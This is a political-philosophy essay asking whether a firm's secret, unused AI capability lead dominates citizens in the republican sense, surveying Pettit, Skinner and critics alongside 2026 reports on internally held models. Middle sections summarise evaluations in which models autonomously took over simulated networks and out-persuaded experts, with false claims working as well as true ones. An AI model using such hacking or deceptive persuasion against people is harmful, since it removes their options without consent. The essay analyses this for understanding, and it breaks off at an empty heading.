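# Republican non-domination and the secret, unused AI capability lead

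## A secret, unused AI lead and the question it raises

In political philosophy, republicanism is the theory that a person is unfree whenever someone else has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if the holder never uses that power. The name refers to the Roman republic, whose citizens contrasted the free person with the slave, and is unrelated to the American party. Republican writers usually apply the theory to husbands, employers and governments. It is less clear whether it applies to an AI company that has secretly built a system far stronger than anyone else's and done nothing harmful with it. If it does, the company is making many people less free who have never heard of its system. If it does not, republicans have to explain how the company differs from a kind slave-owner, whose slaves they consider unfree however gently they are treated.

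### Why developers hold systems stronger than those they sell

An AI developer has a capability lead when its strongest model can do much more than the models other people can use. Such a lead is naturally measured in time. The American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that Logan Graham, who heads the company's team for probing dangerous abilities, expected other developers to release models with similar powers in six to eighteen months. A developer can have a lead over the public without having one over its rivals. Axios also reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was already finishing a similar model for a small set of companies.

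Some gap between what a company has and what it sells is normal, since testing takes time. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and revision before it released GPT-4 in 2023. A longer or permanent gap needs other reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) collected such reasons in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which they interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was competition, because a company that sells a model able to speed up AI research speeds up its rivals. Participants in ten interviews cited computing power, because a chip cannot serve customers and do research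 at the same time. One participant guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using that computing for research than by selling it to the public. Six worried that others would copy or misuse a released model.

Participants in the same interviews also gave reasons to expect release. Developers need revenue and new investment, governments might step in, insiders leak, and companies like to boast. Companies could also keep their best model secret while selling others. One participant expected them to train a very large model, keep it, and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it. The study is better evidence of which motives people in the field find natural than of how often each will decide what companies do. Most of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, and the interviewers found ten of their 25 participants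 through recommendations and professional contacts.

### What "unused" and "secret" mean

Companies rarely leave their internal models idle. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using them for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining core infrastructure. For an argument about freedom, a lead is therefore "unused" when the company has not used it against outsiders, for example by breaking into their computers or campaigning to change their minds, even if the model is in use inside the company.

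Research use still affects people outside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public products, because a company's choices about its best systems determine what everyone else will be able to use and when. This influences other people's lives, but it is not yet interference, which in republican theory means intentionally removing one of a person's options, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A company that uses a strong model to design next year's product need not do any of these things to the people who will buy it.

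Secrecy about a model comes in three degrees. In the mildest, outsiders know that the model exists and roughly what it can do, but have no access to it. In the second, they know that a stronger model exists but not how much stronger it is. In the third, they don't know that it exists. The term "hidden lead" covers the second and third degrees. Charnock and colleagues find no standard procedure for developers to report on the models they use internally, so a lead can stay hidden without any plot, simply because nobody has to mention it.

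### The public record of 2026

Anthropic put an early version of Mythos into internal use on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes its tests of the model, staff first spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's own systems. The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, Nolan's *Fortune* article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had left a draft announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed and that some early customers were trying it.

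On 7 April the company announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's ability to attack software. It shared the model for defensive work with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's announcement of this programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into a way to take complete control of a machine.

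A public version came out on 9 June, about three and a half months after internal use began. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that this version, Fable 5, routed risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The public therefore got the model without the abilities that had led the company to withhold it.

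By August Anthropic again had a stronger model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, published on 14 August, drew on the company's latest risk report, which disclosed an internal system called "Model 2". Staff used it heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it. How far ahead Model 2 was is hard to tell. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026), goes through the figures. On the company's general index of capability, the model was only about a month's progress ahead. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, which is a large jump. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer measured improvements. This is the middle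 degree of secrecy, and it persisted after a 186-page disclosure.

On 8 September, within a week of releasing its flagship GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased, more powerful model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 24 November, Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both held models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that people inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. The story relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so the comparison depends on their judgement. Neither company disputed it in the replies Mills quoted. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, while Anthropic answered that "keeping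 a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Outsiders knew something about every one of these leads, which could hardly have been recorded otherwise. The closest example of a wholly secret lead is the month between 24 February and 26 March, though some customers had access by the end of it. Observers can date the episode only because a configuration error and a later document revealed it. Naming a wholly secret lead that exists today would end its secrecy, so such a lead can only be studied as a hypothetical.

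### The standard case

Suppose a firm has trained a model about a year ahead of any the public can use. The model can break into most software and persuade people at scale. Nobody outside the firm knows about it. The firm has used it only for internal research, and the managers mean no harm.

The details are invented but not far-fetched. A one-year lead falls within Graham's range of six to eighteen months, and a model that can break into most software goes some way beyond the hacking abilities Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. The model's power to persuade is an assumption, included because breaking into people's computers and changing their opinions are different ways of influencing their choices, and an argument about freedom should cover both.

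The remaining details rule out the usual grounds for complaint. The firm has not used the model against anyone, so nobody has been injured. Its managers mean well, so there is no malice and a future injury is much less likely. People do not fear the model because they have never heard of it. All that remains is the firm's ability to do a great deal to a great many people if it chose. If that ability is objectionable in itself, the standard case should make this clear.

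A verdict on a secret, unused lead does not carry over directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, because the public partly knows about their leads. That knowledge gives people a reason to be afraid, which they lack when the lead is secret, but it also allows journalists, customers and officials to respond. Whether and how partial knowledge affects the verdict still has to be worked out.

### Two ideas of freedom

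Whether the firm makes anyone less free depends first on what freedom is. Most liberals have held some form of freedom as non-interference, the view that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with their choices and are not likely to. Republicans instead understand freedom as non-domination, which is security against anyone having uncontrolled power to interfere in one's basic liberties. These are the choices that a society treats as important to a free life, such as speaking, associating with others, moving about and managing one's own affairs.

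An example in *Domination and Subordination*, by the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), shows how non-domination differs from non-interference. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out for or against the government, but chooses not to use it at election time, and the worker speaks freely. If the employer is reliably indulgent, a believer in non-interference has little to object to, because nobody has interfered or is about to. Pettit answers that the worker has latitude but not liberty, because the worker speaks with the employer's permission and the employer's will remains "ultimately in charge".

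The disagreement about the employer also applies to the firm. If freedom is non-interference, citizens in the standard case look as free as they were before the firm trained its model, since the firm leaves them alone and its managers wish them well. But they may already have lost something if freedom is non-domination, because the security of their bank accounts, their private messages and perhaps their political opinions now depends on the managers' continued goodwill. Liberals can reply that even a small chance of disaster matters. That reply makes the objection depend on the size of the chance, whereas the republican objection is meant to hold even when the chance is very small.

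### The argument in five premises

The republican case against the firm takes five steps:

1. Unused power can dominate. Someone who could interfere with other people more or less at will makes them less free, even while leaving them alone.
2. The lead is a power of that kind. Holding such a model gives the firm the ability to interfere in the choices of people outside it.
3. The dominated need not know. People can be subject to a power they have never heard of.
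4. Nothing outside the firm controls the power. No law, regulator, rival or public pressure effectively stops the firm from using the model as it likes.
5. The firm thereby wrongs citizens. It does them an injustice by holding the lead as it does, and they would have a complaint against it if they knew.

A defender of non-interference will reject the claim that unused power can dominate people, which is enough to reject the whole argument. An engineer might accept that claim but doubt that a model in a data centre amounts to power over anybody, given the staff, computing and time an attack would take. A lawyer is likely to point out that breaking into computers is already a crime and that the firm's managers can go to prison like anyone else. Pettit's paper directly supports the claims that unused power can dominate people and that its victims may be unaware of it, but it discusses power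 in general and leaves open whether an AI lead is an instance.

Premises 1 to 4, if true, establish that citizens are dominated, but the last step, that the firm has wronged them, needs its own argument. Pettit says that a person can have a just complaint about domination when there is no offender to blame, and that the complaint may then be against the state, which could have put things right. A republican could therefore accept that the firm's secret model makes citizens less free and still hold that the fault lies with the legislature that allowed it.

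## Why unused power can make people unfree

### The slave of a kindly master

The claim that unused power can dominate people starts from the old example of a Roman master who is kind to a slave, gives few orders, never uses violence and lets the slave come and go. If freedom is non-interference, this slave is nearly free. Republicans think the slave is unfree because, as Lovett and Pettit (2019) argue in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, the master leaves the slave alone only while the master stays well disposed, so the slave does everything with his permission. A kind master's slave has a better life than a cruel master's, but both are dominated in the same sense. Lovett and Pettit say the same of wives in nineteenth-century Britain and America. Law and custom left husbands wide discretion to use violence or physical restraint against their wives, so even a wife whose husband never did so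 depended on his goodwill.

Pettit (2019), in *The General Will, the Common Good, and a Democracy of Standards*, adds the Roman example of the slave without a master. Such a person had nobody to obey, yet the Romans did not consider them free, because they lacked a citizen's protection against falling under somebody's power. Freedom in this tradition is a protected status, so merely having no master is not enough.

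The kindly treated slave is a vivid example, but it does not isolate the effect of unused power, because a master's kindness does not remove the other burdens of slavery. Lovett and Pettit mention the northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act in the United States. A defender of non-interference can therefore attribute the slave's unfreedom to officials who would actually drag a runaway back. The employer who could fire a worker for speaking out but chooses not to is a cleaner test because the case involves little besides unused power, though intuitions about it are also weaker.

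### Roman law and the quarrel with Charles I

The idea is much older than the theory now called republicanism. The historian Quentin Skinner traces it to Roman jurists, historians and moral philosophers. His 2001 lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty* follows the definitions used by medieval English lawyers back to the Digest, a collection of Roman legal writings. The Digest's opening pages divide all people into the free and the slaves, and define slavery as subjection, contrary to nature, to someone else's dominion, so a free person is someone under nobody's dominion. The English jurist Henry de Bracton adopted the distinction in about 1260, and Sir Thomas Littleton repeated it in the fifteenth century.

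Members of Parliament used these texts against Charles I. In the Petition of Right of 1628, they accused the king of forcing his subjects to lend him money and of imprisoning people without showing cause. Skinner finds that the king's critics objected even more to the view of rights behind this interference than to the interference itself. They argued that if the king could take away his subjects' liberties with impunity, then all his subjects, even those he had never interfered with, held those liberties only as licences or privileges. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes was partly trying to discredit this argument when he defined liberty in *Leviathan* (1651) as the absence of external impediments.

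The critics also drew on the Roman historian Tacitus to describe how dependence affects people. Subjects of an absolute ruler avoid any word or deed that he might take as a reproach, and they cannot safely decline to agree with him. Tacitus describes senators under the emperor Tiberius competing to propose the most servile measures, though nobody had directly threatened them. One claim here is that people who know they depend on a ruler's goodwill censor themselves and flatter him. The other is that the ruler's power makes them unfree whatever they do about it. Skinner's lecture sometimes attributes the loss of liberty to people's awareness of their dependence and sometimes to the mere existence of the power. Only the second claim can apply to the standard case, where outsiders know nothing about the firm's model.

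In *Liberty as Independence*, Quentin Skinner argues that until the late eighteenth century, most people in the English-speaking world understood liberty as not being subject to someone else's arbitrary power. The mathematician Richard Price applied this idea to Britain's American colonies, writing that people under the power of masters are not free "however equitably and kindly they may be treated". By the early nineteenth century, most writers instead took liberty to be the absence of restraint. Skinner attributes the change to panic about democracy after the American and French revolutions. Other historians disagree, and some deny that there were ever two distinct ideas. The history shows at least that Pettit did not invent the idea to suit a modern theory, though it does not show that the idea is correct. For most of the period Skinner covers, only a small male elite enjoyed this liberty.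 His main evidence that the idea itself did not require this restriction is Mary Wollstonecraft, who wanted the same liberty for women.

### The parts of Pettit's definition

Pettit holds that an agent dominates a person in a choice to the extent that the agent has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or nearly at will.

The dominator has to be an agent, either an individual or an organised body such as a company. Illness and bad weather can stop people from doing things, but they do not dominate anyone. Poverty and sexist customs do not dominate in the primary sense either, although they make it easier for particular people and companies to do so. The agent also has to know about its power, since someone unaware of having the means to interfere cannot choose to use them.

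To dominate others, an agent needs a power to interfere, which it may never use. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls this standby control and compares the agent to a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses a bicycle to illustrate three of the forms interference can take. Someone who destroys your bicycle by driving over it removes the option of riding it. Someone who slashes a tyre replaces that option with a worse one, riding after a repair. Telling a credulous person that only idiots ride bicycles misrepresents the option. A neighbour who credibly threatens to slash the tyre also interferes, even before touching it. Penalties replace options too, because speaking freely is a different option from speaking and losing your job. Offering a reward is not interference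 as long as the person can refuse it, since the original option is still there.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a person unfree. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer count only prevention, so on their view a penalty does not by itself make a person unfree to do the thing penalised. Philippe Van Parijs also counts hindrances that nobody knowingly imposed. Pettit takes a position between these. He excludes accidents but holds that deception and manipulation can reduce freedom, which matters for any power that works by changing people's minds.

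### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

Republicans have had the most trouble defining "at will." Older writers spoke of arbitrary power, which Pettit at first defined as the capacity to act without being obliged to track the interests of the people affected. Some of his followers still use that definition. Skinner objects that early modern writers never contrasted arbitrariness with the tracking of interests. The definition also makes people's freedom depend on what their interests are, so a dispute about whether they are free could turn into a dispute about what is good for them.

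Pettit now distinguishes an arbitrary power of interference from a power of arbitrary interference. In the first phrase, "arbitrary" describes the power and means roughly "unchecked". In the second, it presumably expresses a judgement that the interference is bad or unjustified. Suppose one landlord can evict tenants only for unpaid rent, and only after a court agrees, while another can evict anyone at any time but in practice evicts only people who have not paid. The second landlord has an arbitrary power to evict, even if none of the evictions are unjustified. Critics who overlook this distinction conclude that the republican definition of freedom already contains a theory of right and wrong. Pettit denies this. On his reading, whether the second landlord dominates the tenants depends on the checks on the landlord's power.

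Lovett and Pettit say that people are free in a choice to the extent that nobody has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in it. Republicans disagree about who must control that ability. Some require that the person affected exercise control, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by allies or by well-designed laws. They agree that the control must hold whatever the powerful party wants. A master's kindness makes him less likely to try to interfere, while a law with penalties makes him less likely to succeed if he tries. Republicans want to reduce his chance of success, however unlikely he is to try. The protection need not be perfect, as long as interference carries serious enough consequences. Paying the powerful not to interfere is not sufficient, because they keep the ability to do so.

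The kindly master's character should therefore make no difference to whether he dominates, and Frank Lovett denies that self-restraint even reduces domination. Pettit is slightly less strict. In a 2012 book he allowed that an inner obstacle might count if it disabled the holder in the way a deep-seated neurosis does. In his handbook chapter he also says that how far one agent dominates another depends partly on how "psychologically congenial" the first finds intrusion. This concession is hard to square with the rest of the theory. If a strong distaste for intrusion reduces a person's ability to intrude, a very kind master dominates his slave a little less than a cruel one does, and the managers in the standard case could make a similar claim about themselves. Pettit can reply that ordinary kindness is a preference that a person may drop and a disabling aversion is not, though the two will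 not always be easy to tell apart.

### From a dominated choice to a dominated person

Pettit reserves the serious complaint for domination in the basic liberties, which amounts to domination of the person. Someone who can decide where you sit in a café also has power over one of your choices, but it hardly matters. The basic liberties include speech, association, movement, religion, owning and trading property, and changing jobs. Everyone must be able to exercise them at once, which rules out taking whatever one likes, and they must still be worth having when everyone does. A right to address a meeting at any moment fails the second condition, because nobody wants to speak while everyone else is speaking. Rules of debate turn it into a liberty that all can enjoy. The list changes with culture and technology, so a modern citizen may need protection in choices that no Roman faced.

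Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without any reason that comes from the other's power to interfere. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a timid person who cowers before a harmless neighbour still passes it, and a slave fails it even if he defiantly stares down his master. People can also pass the test despite a good deal of inequality. For example, the fact that some citizens can afford private aircraft does not by itself give others reason to defer to them. People need no legal safeguard against trivial penalties, and the prospect of disgrace is sometimes clearly enough to restrain the rich.

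Pettit holds, with Cicero, that citizens have freedom equally or not at all. Two people with different wealth and opportunities can share the status of a free person. He rejects measuring a person's freedom by adding up their undominated choices, partly because nobody knows how to do the sum. Domination varies in how long it lasts, what kind of interference is available and what obstacles the powerful face.

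The emphasis on status has led some sympathetic writers to drop freedom from the explanation. *What Is the Point of Nondomination?* proposes that protecting people from domination matters because it gives them a civic status as equals. The proposal keeps the republican view that goodwill is not enough but bases it on equality. This would change the premise about the firm to a complaint that its managers hold a position above other citizens, whether or not anyone's choices had become less free.

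### Pettit's argument against Berlin

Pettit offers an argument for readers who do not share the intuition about the slave. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher who made non-interference the best-known account of freedom, had argued against Hobbes's view of freedom. Pettit uses the same kind of reasoning against Berlin.

1. For Hobbes, people are free when nothing prevents them from doing what they want to do.
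2. A prisoner who longs to leave could then become free by learning to enjoy prison life. That is absurd.
3. Freedom in a choice therefore requires that every option be open, including those the person does not want. Berlin pictured the options as doors.
4. Suppose that a doorkeeper intends to shut one of the doors. If open doors were all that freedom required, the person could become free by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving it open.
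5. That is absurd too, so freedom also requires that there be no such doorkeeper.

Few philosophers would now defend Hobbes's view of freedom, which implies that a prisoner who wants to stay in his cell is free. Pettit thinks the view's only remaining supporters may be economists who equate freedom with getting what one prefers. Berlin and the republicans agree that a free person must have all the relevant options open, not just the preferred one. They disagree about whether someone who keeps those options open by flattering a powerful person is free.

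A prisoner who learns to like the cell is still locked in, whereas successful flattery does keep a door open. People often gain freedom by winning over whoever is in charge, as when an inmate talks the governor into an early release. A defender of non-interference can therefore accept that flattery makes people freer and still explain what is wrong with having to flatter. The flatterer cannot both tell the doorkeeper an unwelcome truth and keep the door open. Defenders of the prevention view treat penalties in much the same way, saying that a fine for doing something reduces a person's overall freedom because it prevents the person from doing it without paying.

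This reply works less well for the kindly master, who needs no flattery. Every combination of options is open to his slave, so a defender of non-interference has to say that depending on his goodwill does not make the slave less free. Pettit's argument does not settle this either. It needs the further premise that the source of the goodwill makes no difference, so that if goodwill won by fawning leaves a person unfree, goodwill freely given does too. This is plausible, since in both cases the master decides which options stay open. But the argument persuades only someone who already agrees that the successful flatterer is unfree.

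The argument does challenge Berlin, who refuses to let a person's freedom depend on that person's own wishes and so has to explain why it may depend on someone else's. One explanation is that other people's wishes, unlike one's own, determine which doors are open. Liberals who count probable as well as actual interference can add that an unreliable doorkeeper already makes people less free. Berlin may have had some sympathy for the republican side. Pettit notes a passage where Berlin says that a free person needs room "within which I am legally accountable to no one", and people would still be accountable to a doorkeeper who never intervened.

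### Must a dominator actually interfere?

In a 2008 chapter on Pettit and male domination, the feminist philosopher Marilyn Friedman proposed that people dominate others only when they arbitrarily interfere with them or try to. She worried partly that Pettit's account would count every strong or persuasive person as a dominator, but her more distinctive concern was care. Someone nursing a helpless patient could infect a wound instead of cleaning it, so if being able to harm someone is enough to dominate them, devoted carers dominate the people they look after. Pettit has accepted a version of this, saying that in a state of nature, without laws, caring parents dominate their children as much as uncaring ones do. For Friedman, unequal power in a loving relationship is not unjust unless someone abuses it.

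Victoria Costa replied in *Is Neo‐Republicanism Bad for Women?* (2013) that, on Friedman's proposal, a wife who escapes her husband's violence by constantly placating or avoiding him is not dominated, because he neither interferes nor tries to. Yet his power shapes how she spends her days, and a theory that finds no domination because he does not interfere misses what is wrong with the marriage. On care, Costa argues that legal and social penalties for abuse reduce domination in the home without making abuse physically impossible, so carers who face such penalties need not count as dominators merely because they could do harm.

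Friedman's position can account for some of this. A husband who has let it be known that he will hit his wife if she crosses him has already made a credible threat, which is interference on Pettit's own definition. The harder case is a wife whose husband has never threatened her, but who has seen what other husbands do and concludes that hers might do the same. Some theorists would count her as dominated because men have used this power against women like her. On this middle position, an unused power can dominate someone only if that kind of power has been used at some time against somebody relevantly similar.

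The firm in the standard case has no such history, and nobody is placating its managers. A closer example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia, imagines that Columbus sailed around the edges of the Americas without landing, and that Europeans never used their power to destroy the societies there. Many people would hesitate to call that European domination. A republican can answer that the inhabitants would still have owed their safety to the Europeans' choice to sail on, as a kindly master's slave owes an untroubled day to the master. But law and custom support the master's power over the slave, while the people on the shore might never have seen the ships. Costa's example shows that unused power can dominate people who arrange their lives around it. For people who do not, the case for the premise still depends on the example of the kindly master and the idea that being able to act only because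 someone else allows it is enough to make a person unfree.

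## When an AI lead counts as power over citizens

Domination is a relation between an agent and a person, so a capability gap between models is not enough to establish it. A firm could be a year ahead of everyone at composing music or predicting the weather and have no new way to interfere with anybody. Whether a lead is a dominating power depends on what the model can do, who can direct it and what those people know about it.

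### Possible for an agent, or possible that there will be one

In a 2023 book, the philosopher Niko Kolodny accuses republicans of "possibilism", which means objecting merely because a powerful agent treats people badly in some imaginable world. His own objection is to people being set beneath others in the actual world. Nearly everything bad is possible in some sense, so if mere possibilities made people unfree, unfreedom would be everywhere.

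Pettit answers that Kolodny overlooks a distinction. It may be possible *for* an agent to interfere with you, meaning that the agent exists, has the means and would interfere if it chose to. Or it may be possible *that* some agent will come to have this power, because a new agent appears or an existing one gains the resources. Pettit counts only the first as domination. The second is a risk of domination later.

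Whether someone can already interfere with you or might only gain the ability later, you have reason to worry in proportion to how likely interference is. If they already can, you can also object to living under their power, however unlikely they are to use it. For example, you can object to your neighbour holding a key to your house even if you are sure they will never use it. If the neighbour has no key but might one day learn to pick locks, you face only a risk, and probably a small one.

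The distinction rules out some loose claims about AI. A company that may build a dangerous model in ten years does not dominate anyone today, even if lawmakers should prepare for it. Anyone who claims that a lead dominates citizens must identify an existing agent with an existing ability.

### Firms, teams and crowds

A company must also be capable of holding power. Lovett and Pettit contrast companies with mere multitudes, such as shoppers whose combined purchases move a price without any of them trying to. The members of a group agent organise themselves to form fairly reliable common judgements, keep fairly coherent purposes and coordinate their efforts. Corporations usually do this through a hierarchy that can promote or dismiss people. A corporation therefore has a lasting will and can decide what to do in unforeseen situations. A team, such as consumers boycotting a producer, acts together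 for a limited purpose and has no will beyond it.

A master can interfere in almost anything his slave does, but a company dominates outsiders only in matters it can decide. An AI firm that exists to build and sell models may have no procedure for deciding whether to read a citizen's email. This limit gives citizens little protection, because managers can add new matters to the agenda whenever they like.

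Once republicans accept that groups can dominate, they have to explain why not every group that could form does so. Keith Dowding raised this in 2011 as "the coalition problem". Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) develops it with a story about three masters and a slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. Although all three are kind, Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, because he does what he wants only with their joint permission and would be wise to stay in their favor.

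Simpson's more realistic case is a Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. He is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off one attacker. But if an angry Brahmin looks for an accomplice, the Dalit's safety depends on the bystanders refusing to join in. If every villager came to reject caste, he would be safe, but only because of their convictions, and republicans hold that a powerful party's good convictions don't make anyone free. Simpson concludes that everyone who lives among other people is dominated, including kings and generals. If so, an AI firm would not be special in dominating people.

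Lovett and Pettit reply that a crowd that could form is not yet able to do anything. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her together, though none could alone. Even if two of them would like to attack her, they can do so as a pair only if three conditions hold:

1. Each wants the two of them to interfere with her.
2. They share an awareness of this, so that each knows the other wants it and knows that the other knows.
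3. They share an awareness of a way to act on it, such as a time and a place.

Strangers rarely meet the last two conditions, and sounding out a neighbour about a mugging is dangerous in a reasonably healthy society, so the jogger faces a possible-that. By contrast, a group that lacks only the wish to interfere is what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team. They describe a café in the American South in the early twentieth century, where every white customer knows that the others will back anyone who orders a black customer to leave. The white customers dominate the black customer even if none of them gives that order.

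This reply works better for the park than for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit concede that any two of the three might easily come to an understanding, which would give the slave good reason to be afraid. They say that he would then be afraid of a power that may soon exist, and that he is not yet dominated. That difference may matter little to the slave. But the dispute matters less for the firm than it first appears to, because the firm already has common purposes, a chain of command and one set of computers. Simpson's view implies that the firm dominates people, as everybody else does. Lovett and Pettit's view implies that the firm can dominate people, though passers-by in a park generally do not.

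### What a strong model lets its holder do

The best evidence on how a model could help its holder remove, worsen or misrepresent people's options comes from tests of hacking and persuasion.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, ran in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network was small and weakly defended, with nobody watching for intruders, and the model started with access to it.

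Eight months later the models could get past better defences. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke through in every completed run without human help, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. There was still no security team to notice the intrusion, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that progress in frontier models changes the calculation of risk for all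 organisations.

The institute ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not apply to ordinary customers. They are a better guide to what a developer can do, because the developer decides whether its own staff work with safeguards. How far such a firm could interfere at will depends on the target. The evidence that it could is already strong for poorly defended systems but only suggestive for a bank with an alert security team. Republicans treat domination as a matter of degree, so a firm can dominate some people more than others, depending on how well their accounts and devices are protected.

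Someone who controls a person's accounts can remove options by locking the person out. They can also replace an option, which on Pettit's account only requires making a penalty that matters to the person more likely. If an intruder made sure that a critic's private messages reached her employer whenever she published an article, she could still publish, but with a consequence she had not faced before. Silent spying is harder to classify because the intruder reads her messages without ever using them. Still, she can no longer write to a friend and nobody else, though she believes she can, so a republican can plausibly count the spying as interference.

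The firm cannot threaten people with the model without revealing that it exists, though it could threaten to publish what the model had found without saying how it got the material. The other forms of interference need no disclosure, and some work better without it.

### Persuasion and deception

Honest persuasion is not interference if the listener can weigh the reasons. A power to persuade becomes a power to interfere when its holder can use it to deceive or manipulate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both powers from four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

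In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, typically lasting 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and the AI systems moved it a further 4.6 points. Coaching 43 of the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. When persuaders asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with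 AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser.

Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims closely predicted how far opinions moved. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and whether participants thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. A holder could therefore expect misleading people about their options to work about as well as informing them.

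Several things limit this power. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to talk and were paid for it. A firm cannot make strangers sit through fifteen minutes of argument, and it would need a channel to reach them, such as a popular chatbot or social media accounts. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI suppliers could influence public contests by deciding which positions their systems will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to those systems.

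The experiments also used models that were not secret, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They show that current models persuade better than experts in text, but not how much an extra year would add. The hacking results better support the claim that a lead is a power over people, because an intruder does not need the victim to take part.

### Platforms and people who never signed up

Republicans have already applied the idea of domination to technology companies, but mostly to companies whose products people use or whose systems make decisions about them. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media dominate people both as individuals and as members of political communities. In Hamilton's example of individual domination, a man who wants to buy a surprise engagement ring shops in a private browser window so that targeted ads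 on his other devices don't give the plan away. He is already working around the algorithm, although it has not yet interfered with him. Politically, the companies can influence elections while operating across borders and changing their products faster than states can regulate them.

Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, finds that developers and deployers of AI systems in fields such as healthcare and public administration have uncontrolled power over the people those systems affect. This is partly because they make the important decisions, and partly because the systems are opaque, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for what the systems do. Economic and political arrangements also strengthen developers and make it harder for others to challenge them.

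Much of this carries over to the standard case, where the firm also makes all the decisions and outsiders cannot challenge them. But the man with the ring shows how a known power changes people's conduct, and nobody changes their conduct because of a model they have never heard of. Users of a platform can also remove part of its power over them by leaving, though leaving may be difficult. People can't escape a hidden model that can break into most software this way, because they need not be the firm's customers to be within its reach. Maas's account already extends beyond direct users to society at large, so it could cover these people. Whether domination requires some social relationship between the parties is a separate dispute.

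Maas also cites Francis Fukuyama and colleagues, who compared the power of the largest technology companies to a loaded gun lying on a table, where the wrong person might pick it up. The comparison fits the hidden lead better than it fits the platforms, whose algorithms operate every day. It also raises practical questions, such as whether the gun is really loaded, whether anyone knows it is there, and who can reach it. The answers differ across variations of the standard case.

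### A usable model and one still to be built

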